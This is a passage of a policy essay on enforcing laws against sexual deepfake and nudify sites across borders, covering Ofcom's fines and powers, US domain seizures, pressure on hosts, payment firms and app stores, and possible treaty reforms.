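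The size of the fine probably matters as well. On average, the two companies that paid Ofcom owed £67,500 each, while the nine that hadn't paid owed more than £750,000 each. With 11 companies this could easily be a coincidence, and 4chan refused to pay £20,000 as firmly as it refused £450,000. But it is what one would expect if owners compare the cost of their options. Suppose a site earns £150,000 a year from British visitors and Ofcom fines it £600,000. Paying costs four years of British income. Blocking Britain costs £150,000 a year and ends the breach, while ignoring Ofcom costs nothing until a court orders a block. An owner with no British assets therefore has no financial reason to pay, and chooses between blocking Britain and ignoring Ofcom.

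Ofcom can currently seek a business disruption measure only against a site that is still breaking the law, so a provider that blocks British users can leave its fine unpaid without risking such a measure. Griffiths has asked Parliament to consider letting Ofcom use these measures for non-payment alone.

People are sometimes easier to pressure than companies. According to 4chan, the information notice it received from Ofcom warned of up to two years in prison. Ignoring Ofcom isn't a crime in America, which rules out extradition, but the threat could still deter a manager who wants to visit London. It doesn't work on an owner nobody can identify.

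In the cloned-actor case, the social network sells advertising in every country where the adverts appear, so a regulator in any of them could fine it and expect to be paid, although neither the actor nor the investors would receive any of the money. But if Ofcom fined the owner of the small site that still shows the Manchester woman's images, he could block British visitors, keep his money and leave her images up for everybody else.

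## Cutting off a site that ignores the law

The owner of a website can hide, but the site needs other firms to register its domain name, host its pages and process its payments. Those firms usually have offices and lawyers, so an authority that can't reach the owner may be able to reach them. The effect depends on how easily the owner can replace them.

| Supplier | Who can make it act, and on what basis | Speed | How the site gets round it |
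|---|---|---|---|
| Domain registry | A court in the registry's country, by criminal seizure warrant | Days after a judge signs | A new name for the same server |
| Hosting company | Local courts and police; in the EU, anyone who sends notice of obviously illegal content | Hours to weeks | Another host |
| Payment firm | Card networks, under their own rules; a British court, at Ofcom's request | Days to months | A front business or cryptocurrency |
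| Advertising network | The network, under its own rules; a British court, at Ofcom's request | Days | New advertiser accounts |
| App store | The store, under its own rules; a British court, at Ofcom's request | Days | A renamed app, or a website |
| Search engine | The person shown, by a delisting request; a British court, at Ofcom's request | Days | Direct links and new addresses |
| Internet access provider | A court, or in some countries an official | Days in Indonesia; more than a year in Britain | Visitors use a VPN |

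### Why American agents can take a .com name

Browsers use a site's domain name to look up the numerical address of its server. The owner buys the name from a registrar, a retailer that may be anywhere in the world, but each ending, such as .com, has a single registry that keeps the master list of names. The registry for .com is Verisign, which has its headquarters in Virginia. If Verisign changes an entry, browsers everywhere follow the change, even if the owner or the registrar objects.

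The nationality of the owner and the registrar therefore does not matter. In one affidavit for a .com name, the U.S. Department of Justice listed the registrar's address as Tokyo and noted that Verisign manages the name. The department has obtained a similar order against Public Interest Registry, the American organisation that runs .org.

Most country endings are out of reach of American courts because a registry in that country keeps the list of names. An American judge can't compel the Russian registry to change a .ru entry, so prosecutors would need Russia's help. If the registrar is American, as Namecheap is, they can go to it instead, since it can also suspend a name or change its settings. It is less clear who must obey an American court order when a government has hired an American company to run its registry, as Anguilla has for .ai.

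The legal basis for cutting off a site is forfeiture. Anyone convicted under the Take It Down Act must give up property used to commit the crime, and a separate statute lets a judge order its seizure before any conviction. The judge needs probable cause to believe the property would be forfeited after a conviction, and a reason to think a restraining order might not preserve it. Prosecutors don't have to charge anyone first, or even know who the owner is.

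### The June seizures

On 5 June 2026 a magistrate judge in Newark signed the United States District Court's *Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2026) against two .com domain names. Both led to what appeared to be identical copies of a gallery of sexual deepfakes of famous women. One name was registered in 2007 and the other in May 2025, days after MrDeepFakes closed, and a privacy service hid the owner of both. The warrant required Verisign to point the names to government servers and lock them against further changes.

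The case against the site relied on an interview with one of the women shown, who said she hadn't consented to the images being made or published. The agent inferred that many of the others hadn't consented either, because the site invited users to upload fakes of celebrities and told anyone upset by them to get in touch afterwards.

The Take It Down Act covers only forgeries that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic image, but this site had a notice saying that its celebrity pictures were fake unless marked as real. The agent's affidavit didn't discuss the requirement, and the judge approved the seizure. That is mildly encouraging for the Manchester woman, whose images carry a nudify tool's watermark, but a seizure requires much less proof than a conviction, and nobody was there to argue for the owner.

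The domain seizures were the first under the Act, according to *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey. Italian police had told U.S. authorities about the site. U.S. authorities gathered evidence and passed it to Paris under the Budapest Convention, and French police arrested a man in Nice on 10 June. SC Media's *U.S. seizes domains used to publish nonconsensual AI-generated nude images* reports that investigators accuse the man, a 47-year-old French citizen, of being an administrator of the site. Police took about $48,000 in cryptocurrency from his home. French investigators counted 300,000 images of 14,000 people on the site, which had about 4 million views a month.

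He faces up to seven years in prison, more than twice the maximum for publishing a sexual deepfake in France, so prosecutors are presumably relying on a more serious offence as well. Two months earlier, the US Justice Department had refused to help Paris investigate X. This time the ordinary treaty process worked, because American law also treats the site as criminal and the tip had come from a third government.

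### Twelve more sites in Manhattan

On 14 September, the Manhattan District Attorney, Alvin Bragg, announced that his office had seized the domains of 12 sites selling sexual deepfakes of about 1,200 people. His office called it the largest known seizure of celebrity deepfake sites (Manhattan District Attorney's Office, *Manhattan D.A.'s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, 2026). According to Lane's *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites* (2026), the victims were mostly women in public life, and the investigation began with a complaint from one of them.

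Bragg's office used a New York law that makes publishing such images a misdemeanour, punishable by up to a year in jail. It had charged nobody when it announced the seizures, and it did not say where the operators were. Bragg said his office could act as long as a site was "accessible from Manhattan" (Cole, 2026, *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*). Nearly every site in the world would meet that test of New York's jurisdiction, but to enforce a seizure he still needs a registry or registrar that will obey an American court.

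Lane reports that Bragg thought the people hosting the content were a good place to start. Bragg also said his office would try to take down any site that came back under a new name (Greig, 2026, *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites*). There seems to be no public follow-up on whether any of the 12 sites has returned under a new name, or whether the gallery that federal agents seized in June has reappeared.

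### Hosts, card payments and adverts

MrDeepFakes, once the largest site of its kind, went offline in May 2025 without any seizure. Researchers at Stanford and the University of California San Diego had counted 43,000 videos there, with more than 1.5 billion views. Its operators announced that a critical service provider, which they didn't name, had permanently ended its service, that they had lost data, and that they would not relaunch. Reporters from three countries had been investigating the site, and the man they identified as its operator may have decided to stop. Losing a host rarely does so much damage, because a careful owner keeps a copy of the files elsewhere.

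Hosting companies' legal duties vary by country. In the EU, a host that ignores notice of obviously illegal material can lose its immunity. In the United States, section 230 protects hosts from most civil claims, but not from federal criminal law. Content delivery companies such as Cloudflare store only temporary copies of most sites and commonly forward complaints to the host, so a victim at least learns where to complain next.

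Payment firms can cut off a site without a court order, because merchants can take cards only under the card networks' rules. Since 2021 Mastercard has required banks to check that adult sites hold documented consent from everyone shown, which no nudify tool could provide. Site owners get round the rule by running payments through a business that appears to sell something else. In August 2025, 47 attorneys general wrote to payment and search companies to ask what they were doing about sexual deepfakes and to request voluntary action, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta to Companies* (2025).

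Losing card payments hurts a business with a reputation to protect more than it hurts an anonymous one. In May 2025 a large American site for sharing AI models, under pressure from its payment firms, banned models made to imitate real people. Its card processor dropped it anyway, and the site turned to cryptocurrency. A nudify tool that already takes cryptocurrency loses only the customers who won't pay that way, though that may be most of its casual customers.

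Many of those customers find the tools through advertising. In June 2025 Meta sued the Hong Kong-registered company behind one tool to stop it advertising on Facebook and Instagram. The company had kept opening new accounts after Meta removed its adverts. Alexios Mantzarlis, who later co-founded Indicator, had counted more than 8,000 of its adverts on Meta's platforms in the first two weeks of that year. Meta sued in Hong Kong so it would not have to get a foreign judgment recognised there. But it sued over its advertising rules, so a win would stop the adverts but leave the tool online. Meta also took money for the adverts until it caught them.

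App stores are the easiest suppliers to identify, since Apple and Google run nearly all of the market outside China. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, found 55 apps on Google's store and 47 on Apple's that could undress women in photographs. The companies removed dozens of them within days of hearing from the group and journalists. Both stores already banned such apps, which suggests that neither had been enforcing its ban carefully.

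### San Francisco sues the operators

A public authority can also sue the operators themselves. San Francisco's city attorney sued the owners of 16 nudify sites in August 2024 on behalf of the people of California, relying partly on the state's law against unfair business practices. The defendants were in California, New Mexico, Britain and Estonia, according to The Decoder's *San Francisco sues websites over non-consensual AI-generated deepfake porn*.

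By 2025, ten of the sites were offline or "no longer accessible in California", the city attorney said in ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites*. But a site that blocks Californians can still make a fake of a Californian for a customer in Nevada. The city got a stronger result against Briver, which agreed to pay $100,000, accept a permanent injunction and leave the business. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* reports that, before Briver shut down, its sites had let users make fake nudes of children as well as adults.

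### Britain's business disruption measures

On paper, Britain has the most complete set of powers over suppliers. Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom can ask a court for a service restriction order against firms that provide "ancillary" services, such as payments, advertising or search. An access restriction order is stronger and can require internet providers or app stores to block the site. The court can grant one only if a service restriction order has failed to prevent significant harm or would be unlikely to prevent it. Both orders have interim versions for urgent cases.

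Ofcom seems not to have obtained any of these orders by early December 2026. It came closest with a suicide forum run by an American provider, which it began investigating on 9 April 2025. Ofcom's *Online suicide forum investigation and review of enforcement powers* (2026) describes how the provider first used a geo-block that let some British visitors through. In May 2026 Ofcom fined the provider £950,000 and warned that it was preparing to go to court. The provider then closed a gap that had let registered British users log in without a VPN.

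On 20 July, 467 days after the investigation began, Ofcom announced that it had no legal route left, since a site that properly blocks access from Britain is no longer in breach. Ofcom had considered a conditional order that would take effect if the block came down, but the Act doesn't provide for one. British courts also can't use these measures to shut a site down worldwide. The provider still hadn't paid, and the forum remains online outside Britain.

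In the letter of 6 October about unpaid fines, Griffiths set out the changes that Ofcom would like Parliament to consider:

- orders against sites that have blocked Britain or gone offline but could easily return
- interim orders when Ofcom has grounds to suspect a breach and the matter is urgent, since it now needs almost as much evidence as for a full order
- clear authority for "dynamic" orders, which Ofcom could extend to mirror sites with the same content or branding without returning to court
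- a power for Ofcom itself to require a provider to take urgent interim action

Dynamic orders would be the most useful against deepfake sites, since the June gallery already had a mirror under its second name. England's High Court has used them for years against pirate sites, letting film companies and football leagues send internet providers new addresses for sites the providers have already been ordered to block. But none of these changes would block the images outside Britain.

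### Do the sites come back?

No published study seems to have followed seized deepfake sites over time, so the best evidence comes from other illegal or abusive sites. The closest parallel is a study, led by Anh Vu at Cambridge, of services that knock websites offline for a fee. Police in several countries seized many of the services' domains in two waves, beginning in December 2022. Over half of the sites in the first wave came back, typically within a day, and every site in the second wave came back, in a median of two days. However, the new domains had 80 to 90 per cent less traffic than the old ones. The number of attacks fell after the first wave but recovered within six weeks.

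Vu and two colleagues also studied Kiwi Farms, the forum that later sued Ofcom. In late 2022 Cloudflare and several other companies stopped serving it. The site had outages for several weeks, then came back with about half its former activity and traffic. The researchers concluded that court orders against one supplier after another are unlikely to work unless somebody also stops the people who run the site.

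Blocking by internet providers works better when it covers many sites at once. After British providers blocked only The Pirate Bay in 2012, its users mostly moved to other pirate sites. A study by Brett Danaher and colleagues found that when providers blocked 53 sites in 2014, piracy among the people affected fell by about a fifth.

These findings suggest that a seizure hurts an old gallery more than a nudify tool. The gallery seized in June had used one name for 19 years, and its visitors, bookmarks and search ranking all depended on that name. A tool sells a quick service that hundreds of rivals also offer, so its owner can start again with a new name and some adverts. Consistent with this, nudify sites still drew tens of millions of visitors a month more than a year after San Francisco sued, by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's count, though nobody knows how many they would have drawn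 without the lawsuit.

An arrest probably adds more than the seizure of a domain name. French police have accused a man of helping to run the June site and have taken some of his money. The operators of the Manhattan sites lost their domain names in September but, as far as the public knew, kept their files and customers and remained free.

### Lawful sites and absent owners

Domain seizures have included serious mistakes. In February 2011, US agents pursuing child abuse material seized a domain name that a free service shared among its users. For a few days, visitors to about 84,000 unrelated sites saw a notice accusing the owners of trafficking in child pornography. Agents also seized the domain name of a hip-hop blog in November 2010 after a complaint from the record industry. They returned it more than a year later without charging anyone.

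Blocks by internet providers can also cut off lawful sites, because thousands of sites can share one IP address. Many nudify sites use Cloudflare, which puts customers behind shared addresses. In October 2024, Italy's anti-piracy system blocked a Google Drive address by mistake and cut off ordinary users. Blocking by domain name is more precise, but a visitor can get round it by changing a setting.

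Seizing a site raises a due process objection because the judge decides after hearing only one side. The owner can contest the forfeiture later, but an anonymous owner would have to come forward and risk arrest to do so. An owner whose site advertises sexual fakes of real women deserves little sympathy for that. The one-sided hearing matters more when a site has mixed content, because a seizure also removes the work of people who did nothing wrong. Prosecutors could reduce the problem by showing the judge a sample of the whole site as well as one victim's pictures.

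In Britain, Ofcom attributes some of its slowness to its duties to consult, gather robust evidence and hear the companies. In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, the lawyer Smith (2026) considers such safeguards an inevitable part of giving a regulator wide powers. He also lists complaints from the other side, including the removal of lawful posts and a chilling effect on small, low-risk forums. Ofcom's proposed order against a site that has already broken the law and might return seems a modest step, because a court would still decide. Letting Ofcom impose urgent measures itself is harder to justify, because the court's involvement protects lawful forums from an overconfident official.

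### The small site with the Manchester images

The owner of the small site has ignored the Manchester woman's emails. A free lookup will show her the site's domain ending, its registrar and usually either its host or the content delivery company in front of it. She should complain to the host first, using a notice under European or copyright law if she can, because the host may act within days and without a court order.

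American agents could seize the site's domain name if it ends in .com or .org. The Take It Down Act doesn't require an American victim, and the Manhattan case shows that one complaint can be enough. But the sites seized so far specialised in famous women and held thousands of images. A prosecutor in New Jersey has little reason to spend months on a minor site with four pictures of a woman in Manchester, unless it also has pictures of many other victims. She should still report it, since the agents may already have a file on the site.

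Ofcom (2026) has shown interest in this type of site, opening an investigation in March into the provider of two image boards that host intimate image abuse. In October it announced that it would extend its programme on intimate images to smaller high-risk services, according to Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*. Going by the forum case, she could wait more than a year, and the owner could end the matter at any point by blocking access from Britain.

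She could also ask the High Court herself to make British internet providers block the site. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court accepted that courts can make such orders, in a case luxury brands brought over counterfeit goods. The court relied on the principle behind orders that unmask anonymous posters, but made the brands pay the providers' costs. No victim of a sexual deepfake seems to have tried this, and the block she paid for would work only in Britain.

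A victim's realistic aim is to make the pictures hard to find. If the host drops the site, the owner will probably move it and the pictures to a new address. That address starts with few visitors and no search ranking, and the victim can ask Google and Bing to delist it as soon as it appears. Anyone with the link can still open the page, but few other people will come across it.

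## What countries would have to agree on

If the owner of the small site moves the Manchester woman's pictures to a new host, she has to start again, perhaps in a country with different rules. An agreement between states could spare her some of that work. It would need to provide:

- a minimum offence that every member punishes
- quick access to account records, even for offences with short maximum sentences
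- recognition of each other's removal orders for a narrow class of images
- joint action on hosts, domain names and payments
- an office that helps victims who live in another country

No treaty contains all five, but something close to each already works somewhere, usually for a different crime.

### An offence that covers fakes

Countries could start from the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted on 24 December 2024. According to Biometric Update's *UN’s first cybercrime convention sparks concern over data requests*, it is the first international treaty to recognise sharing intimate images without consent as an offence. Article 16, printed in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), requires members to punish anyone who intentionally sells, distributes or publishes such an image online without the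 consent of the person shown. A state may also require proof that the offender meant to cause harm.

The definition of an intimate image seems to cover leaked photographs but not deepfakes. The image must be a "visual recording" of an adult that shows the person's exposed sexual parts or the person engaged in sexual activity. It must also have been "private at the time of the recording", and the person must still have had a reasonable expectation of privacy at the time of the offence. The Manchester images came from a holiday photograph on a social media page, so nobody recorded anything private, and the body in them isn't the victim's. A prosecutor could point out that the definition covers recordings "made by any means", but the privacy conditions would still apply, and courts usually read criminal definitions narrowly.

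Article 16 lets states go further, and many already do. If two members both punish sharing a sexual deepfake, they meet the Convention's dual criminality condition, even if they call the offence by different names. But a country that punishes only leaked photographs also complies with Article 16, and the Manchester woman needs the treaty to make a difference in countries like that.

The Convention better protects children and people who lose money. Its article on child sexual abuse material covers anything that "depicts, describes or represents" a person under 18 in real or simulated sexual activity. States may limit the article to material showing existing children, which would still include a deepfake of a real girl. Another article covers online deception that makes people part with their property, so the investors in the cloned-actor case are victims of a Convention offence, but the actor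 is not.

A short amendment to Article 16 of the Convention would make it cover fakes. English law covers an image that "shows, or appears to show" a person in an intimate state. The amendment would add that phrase to the article and remove the condition about the original recording.

### Ninety-six signatures and three ratifications

Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counted 96 signatures to the Convention in early December. It needs 40 ratifications to take effect and has three. When 72 countries signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, the research network Global Initiative thought reaching 40 ratifications should not take long. At the first year's pace, it would take more than a decade, though EU members may well ratify as a group.

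Only Azerbaijan, Qatar and Vietnam had ratified the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime by late September 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*). Qatar ratified on condition that the articles on child abuse material, grooming and intimate images don't bind it, because it considers them contrary to Sharia and its social values. So only two countries had fully accepted Article 16, which covers intimate images. The United States, Japan, South Korea, Italy and Denmark had not ratified, and neither had the Seychelles or Belize, where nudify operators have registered companies.

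Human rights groups have opposed the treaty since the drafting. In *Comments on the Draft Text of the United Nations Cybercrime Convention* (2023), ARTICLE 19 and Human Rights Watch asked negotiators to consider whether the article on intimate images belonged in it. They feared that governments would use the article against survivors, and would use the draft's provisions on sexual material against same-sex relationships. If the article stayed, they wanted the offence to depend on the lack of freely given consent. The final version requires that the person shown didn't consent, but it leaves out the offence of taking a secret photograph, which the groups had also requested.

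The larger objection is to the Convention's investigative powers. TechRadar's *New UN cybercrime treaty asks countries to share data and extradite suspects* reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Privacy International and the technology company Cisco joined Human Rights Watch in arguing that the Convention forces countries to set up broad electronic surveillance without adequate protection for rights. Members must help one another collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", defined as an offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Each state sets its own maximums. If two governments both punish criticism of the army with five years in prison, they would have to help each other find the critics.

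Supporters can point out that nothing in the treaty permits the suppression of freedom of expression. A state may refuse a request if the conduct is not a crime in both countries, or if it has substantial grounds to believe that the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions. Supporters can also argue that two repressive governments could cooperate without any treaty. But the safeguards are weaker than they look, because refusal is optional and the rules on judicial review leave the details to domestic law.

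The treaty requires members to be able to order any company that offers services on their territory to hand over subscriber data. Victims need these orders to identify people who post sexual deepfakes, but critics worry that governments could also use them to identify people who post about corruption. A treaty can distinguish between these uses only by listing the offences for which the orders are allowed.

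### Account records for minor offences

Offences the Convention establishes qualify for help with evidence whatever their maximum sentence. The English crime of sharing a fake, which has a two-year maximum, would qualify if Article 16 covered fakes. Article 16 probably doesn't, so the four-year rule applies, which is stricter than the three-year threshold in the agreement between Britain and the United States.

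The Convention improves on current practice in one way. A member that receives a request to preserve data must keep the data for at least 60 days and, if a formal request for it arrives, until the member has decided on that request. In the day-by-day version of the Manchester case, the American platform's duty to preserve the records ended on day 212, long before the treaty request succeeded. Under this rule the duty would not have lapsed, but the British internet provider's 12-month limit would still have run out.

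The United States hasn't signed the Convention, so the British–American agreement is a better place to fix the problem. It runs for five years from October 2022, and both governments must decide by October 2027 whether to extend it. They could add intimate image offences by name, at first only for subscriber data. Lowering the threshold for every offence would be simpler, but it could also cover Britain's offence of sending grossly offensive messages, which carries up to six months in prison, and no American administration is likely to help identify people for that. The EU's e-Evidence Regulation already names specific crimes for which police can get content data whatever the maximum sentence.

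### Removal orders that another country will honour

The Convention's article on victims is the closest it comes to a rule on removal. Members must take effective steps to ensure compliance with requests to remove child abuse material and intimate images, as far as their own legal framework allows. The article doesn't mention orders from other countries, and it uses the definition in Article 16, which leaves the same gap for fakes.

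A much stronger version has applied to terrorist content in the European Union since June 2022. An authority in one member state can send a removal order directly to a hosting company in another, and the company must take the material down throughout the Union within an hour. The host's own country receives a copy and has 72 hours to check whether the order seriously or manifestly breaches the regulation or fundamental rights. If it finds such a breach, the order loses effect and the material goes back up. The company and the person who posted the material can also ask for this check.

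States could copy the mechanism for one class of images: realistic sexual images of an identifiable person who tells the authority in her own country that she didn't consent. Regulators would receive false claims, as platforms do, so an hour is too short, and the order should state that officials have checked the complainant's identity. Because all members would treat such an image as illegal, the order could apply worldwide, which would avoid most of the dispute over global removal.

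The United States is unlikely to let foreign officials give orders to American companies, but it may not need to. The Take It Down Act lets a victim's authorised representative submit removal requests, so Ofcom or Australia's eSafety Commissioner could ask victims for written authority and send requests on their behalf. A platform that ignored one would be breaking American law, though enforcement would depend on whether the FTC chose to act.

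### Why it works inside the European Union

Of existing arrangements, the EU's come closest to the full list. The 2024 directive requires a maximum sentence of at least one year for publishing sexual deepfakes, which meets the threshold for a European Arrest Warrant. Under these warrants, member states surrender suspects to one another, including their own citizens, normally within 60 days of arrest. Prosecutors can send orders for evidence directly to companies, and a civil judgment from one member state can be enforced in another.

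Regulators also have a procedure for complaints about companies in other member states. Under the Digital Services Act, the country where a platform is established supervises it, along with the Commission if the platform is very large. A Swedish regulator that suspects an Irish platform of breaking the rules can ask the Irish regulator to act. The Irish regulator must answer within two months, but it may answer that it sees no breach.

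Other countries can't simply copy this, because it depends on a shared court that can overrule any member and a shared charter of rights. A German judge sends a German citizen to Spain because both countries are bound by the same standards. Countries that share only a treaty have less reason to trust each other.

Denmark has perhaps the most ambitious plan for a right to one's own face, but it has fewer ways than Sweden to get evidence from a platform in Dublin. It has an opt-out from most EU cooperation on crime, which voters kept in a 2015 referendum, so neither the 2024 directive nor the e-Evidence Regulation binds it. On 13 November 2026 the justice committee of its parliament questioned the justice minister, Nicolai Wammen, about sexualised deepfakes of children. *Denmark Questions Platform Liability* (Teige, 2026) reports that the committee wanted to know what the government can do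 at home and internationally to pursue criminal cases against the companies that distribute them.

### Hosts, domains and payments

Countries already act together against hosts of child sexual abuse material through INHOPE, a network of hotlines in more than 50 countries. When the British hotline finds an image on a Dutch server, it passes the report to the Dutch hotline, which contacts the host and the Dutch police. Nobody needs a treaty request, because the material is illegal in both countries. States could fund the same hotlines to handle sexual deepfakes of adults, but staff would then have to judge consent, which they never have to do for images of children.

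Domain name arbitration is an even better precedent. Since 1999, everyone who registers a .com name has agreed, in the contract with the registrar, to arbitration if a trademark owner complains. The trademark owner pays at least $1,500, and a panel usually decides within about two months. If the trademark owner wins, the registrar transfers or cancels the name unless the registrant goes to court within ten business days. The contract applies wherever the registrant lives, so a similar clause for names used mainly to publish or sell sexual deepfakes would reach a registrant in the Seychelles as easily as one in Ohio.

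The obstacle is ICANN, the American non-profit that coordinates domain names and imposes the arbitration clause. Its bylaws forbid it to regulate website content. They allow trademark arbitration because the dispute concerns the name itself. ICANN has since made registrars act against names used for phishing and malware, but it has gone no further. Civil liberties groups would resist any further step, since governments would soon ask for the same treatment of other content.

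Romero-Moreno proposes that Britain, the EU and the United States build identity checks into the standard format for messages between banks, and use it to block payments in real time to jurisdictions that don't comply. This might slow the people behind the cloned actor, but it would also punish everyone in a country because its officials are lax, and push the fraudsters further into cryptocurrency. Blocking payments to named companies would do less damage.

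China has suggested a more targeted approach. Its draft addition to the UN Cybercrime Convention would allow liability for firms that provide advertising, technical support or payment services when they knew, or should have known, that criminals were using them, according to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026). This fits the suppliers of a nudify site well. But the "should have known" standard would push cautious hosts to drop any customer who attracts complaints, and the draft would also make it a crime to intentionally spread false information using AI.

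### Regulators, and someone for victims to call

Regulators can cooperate before their governments reach a formal agreement. In 2022 the online safety regulators of Australia, Britain, Fiji and Ireland founded the Global Online Safety Regulators Network, which has since grown to include France and South Korea. Members exchange experience and try to ask companies similar questions. They can't enforce one another's decisions, and the network can't fine anyone.

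British and Australian privacy regulators began investigating Clearview together in 2020. They shared the evidence, and then each decided under its own law. A joint investigation saves effort, but it doesn't help either regulator collect a fine.

American law allows the FTC to help foreign regulators much more closely on intimate images than it seems to have done so far. The US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 lets the FTC share confidential files with a foreign agency, and use its own powers to demand evidence for that agency, if the agency is investigating conduct substantially similar to what the FTC's laws prohibit. An investigation of a platform that ignores requests to remove sexual deepfakes ought to qualify, since the FTC now enforces that duty itself. The statute expires at the end of September 2027 unless Congress renews it, and the political mood is against renewal. In August 2025 the FTC's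 chairman, Andrew Ferguson, warned large American technology companies that censoring Americans to satisfy British or European rules might break US law, and one of the bills now before Congress would ban some of the help the statute allows.

The UN Convention sets up round-the-clock contact points for police, but victims have no equivalent. Under EU law, a victim of a crime in another member state can often complain to the police where she lives, and they must pass the complaint on. A woman in Lyon, for example, doesn't have to find out which Spanish police station to write to, or in which language.

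The best model for recovering money across borders is the 2007 Hague convention on child support, whose members include Britain, Brazil and the United States. A parent who is owed support by someone abroad applies to an office in their own country, which sends the claim to its counterpart in the debtor's country. That office helps to trace the debtor and normally provides free legal help. A similar system could spare a woman in Manchester much of the cost of suing a man in São Paulo who misused her likeness, but governments would have to justify giving her free legal help that they don't give to other claimants, such as defrauded pensioners.

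### Could likeness follow copyright?

States have solved a similar problem before. In the 1990s, copying music and films across borders became almost free, and lawyers expected endless disputes over whose law applied. Dinwoodie, in the article on deepfakes in American courts, explains why surprisingly few of these disputes reached a full judgment. Two treaties of 1996 settled some basic principles. Building on these, the United States and the EU offered platforms immunity if they removed infringing copies on notice, and in response the platforms built takedown procedures that they ran across borders. A film studio in Paris seldom needs to ask whether French or American law governs a pirated copy, because the same takedown form works under both.

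Trademark law addressed a similar question without a binding agreement. A 2001 recommendation from the World Intellectual Property Organization set out when use of a mark on the internet counts as use in a particular country, and national courts and legislators took it up.

Dinwoodie doubts that likeness will follow the same path as copyright. In 1996 every major country already had copyright law, and they could build on a treaty more than a century old. No comparable norm exists for a person's face or voice. Legal systems disagree about whether the right protects dignity or commercial value, and the two main academic projects on cross-border intellectual property disputes differ on whether their rules cover it.

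That seems right for the cloned actor but too gloomy for the Manchester woman. Since 2025, most of what supported copyright enforcement has been put in place for sexual deepfakes. Platforms that ignore a notice now face legal consequences in the United States, Britain and the EU, and the large ones already share hashes through StopNCII. The formal principle is still missing, but a platform that wants one procedure for all its users can work without it. A treaty would matter more for sites that don't want to cooperate, where the copyright system has also worked least well.

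In *Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023), the Supreme Court held that American trademark law applies only where the relevant conduct happened in the United States, and lower courts have since read that ruling strictly. Dinwoodie also warns that if they treat the NO FAKES bill the same way, it could be "quite toothless" against a replica made abroad, even one that harms an American at home. Congress can avoid this by stating the bill's reach explicitly.

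### What the United States can accept

Most of the relevant companies are American, so an agreement without the United States would leave out the platforms, the largest registries and much of the evidence. But the First Amendment limits what the United States can promise. American courts protect a good deal of false speech, and in August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes. Several state supreme courts, including those of Illinois and Minnesota, have upheld bans on sharing real intimate images without consent, but the US Supreme Court hasn't ruled on bans that cover fake ones.

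| Kind of fake | US federal law | England and Wales | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual, of a child | Crime | Crime | Crime |
| Sexual, of an adult, published | Crime if realistic | Crime | Crime, under national laws due by June 2027 |
| Sexual, of an adult, kept private | No offence | Crime | Each state decides |
| Used to defraud | Crime | Crime | Crime |
| Endorsement without fraud | No general right; state laws vary | Passing off, for the famous | National civil laws vary |
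| False political statement | Mostly protected | Mostly lawful | Varies; can be a crime in Italy |

Based on the table, countries could agree on child abuse material, published sexual fakes of adults and fraud. They could put the subjects they disagree on in a separate document, as the negotiators of the Budapest Convention on cybercrime did. The United States joined the convention in 2006 but stayed out of its 2003 protocol on racist and xenophobic material, which it considered incompatible with the First Amendment. Because the protocol was separate, the other members still had American help with everything else.

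### The case for a narrow treaty and the case for a broad one

The General Assembly has also asked for a draft protocol adding offences to the UN Convention, and states will meet in January 2027 to consider it. Russia has proposed offences including extremism and a catch-all for other intentional unlawful acts that cause substantial harm. Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions* reports that the United States calls the exercise premature because the Convention is still untested. Brazil supports the process, has raised online violence against women and children, and wants to leave out offences that lack enough international consensus.

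Anjum and Abdalla summarise the tests that several of the cautious governments have published for any new offence. Norway asks whether technology materially changes the nature, scale or impact of the conduct. Britain asks whether the Convention is insufficient and whether other international agreements also leave a gap. An offence of publishing sexual deepfakes passes all of these tests, because anyone can now make one in seconds from a public photograph, Article 16 seems not to cover them, and no worldwide treaty covers those depicting adults. Few of the other proposals would pass as many.

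A narrow treaty is also hard to use for censorship. Officials can stretch "false information" to cover almost anything, but a ban on fake nudes is difficult to turn against a newspaper. A narrow treaty also fits the cases investigators report. *Discussion Paper on Deepfakes and Criminal Law* (Peralta Gutiérrez, 2026) describes a Council of Europe survey in which half of the countries that answered had seen cases involving AI, and 77 per cent of the reported offences were sexual deepfakes or child abuse material. Police may recognise sexual cases most easily, so this figure probably overstates their true share.

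The argument for a broad treaty is that a narrow one would leave out some victims. A schoolteacher whose voice is faked in a racist rant may be as likely to lose her job as a woman shown in a fake nude. The distinction between the two cases reflects American constitutional law more than a difference in harm. Treaties also last for decades, and one that names only today's abuses may miss later ones. Governments in Asia and Africa that are mainly worried about scams would also have little reason to spend effort on a treaty about images. Italy's offence shows that a broader law can still have limits.

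Countries have not yet reached a broad agreement. Peralta Gutiérrez found five different national approaches to deepfakes, none of them dominant. The Council of Europe's ministers had asked for a legal instrument on AI and criminal liability, but meeting records show that the working group is now preparing a recommendation on deepfakes. A recommendation is not binding and can't create dual criminality.

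The narrow treaty is the better choice, mainly because most of what the broad one would add is better handled elsewhere. The UN Convention already has an article on fraud. The actor's claim over a face and voice is a civil matter on which countries don't yet agree, and a non-binding recommendation, like the one on trademarks, could bring their laws closer. The main drawback of the narrow treaty is that the schoolteacher would still depend on the libel law of whichever country she could sue in.

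A protocol to the Budapest Convention would suit the narrow version better than one to the UN Convention. Budapest has about 80 members, including the United States and Japan, and its police contact points already work. But countries have been slow to ratify its last protocol, on faster access to evidence, so a new one probably wouldn't help victims whose pictures are online today.
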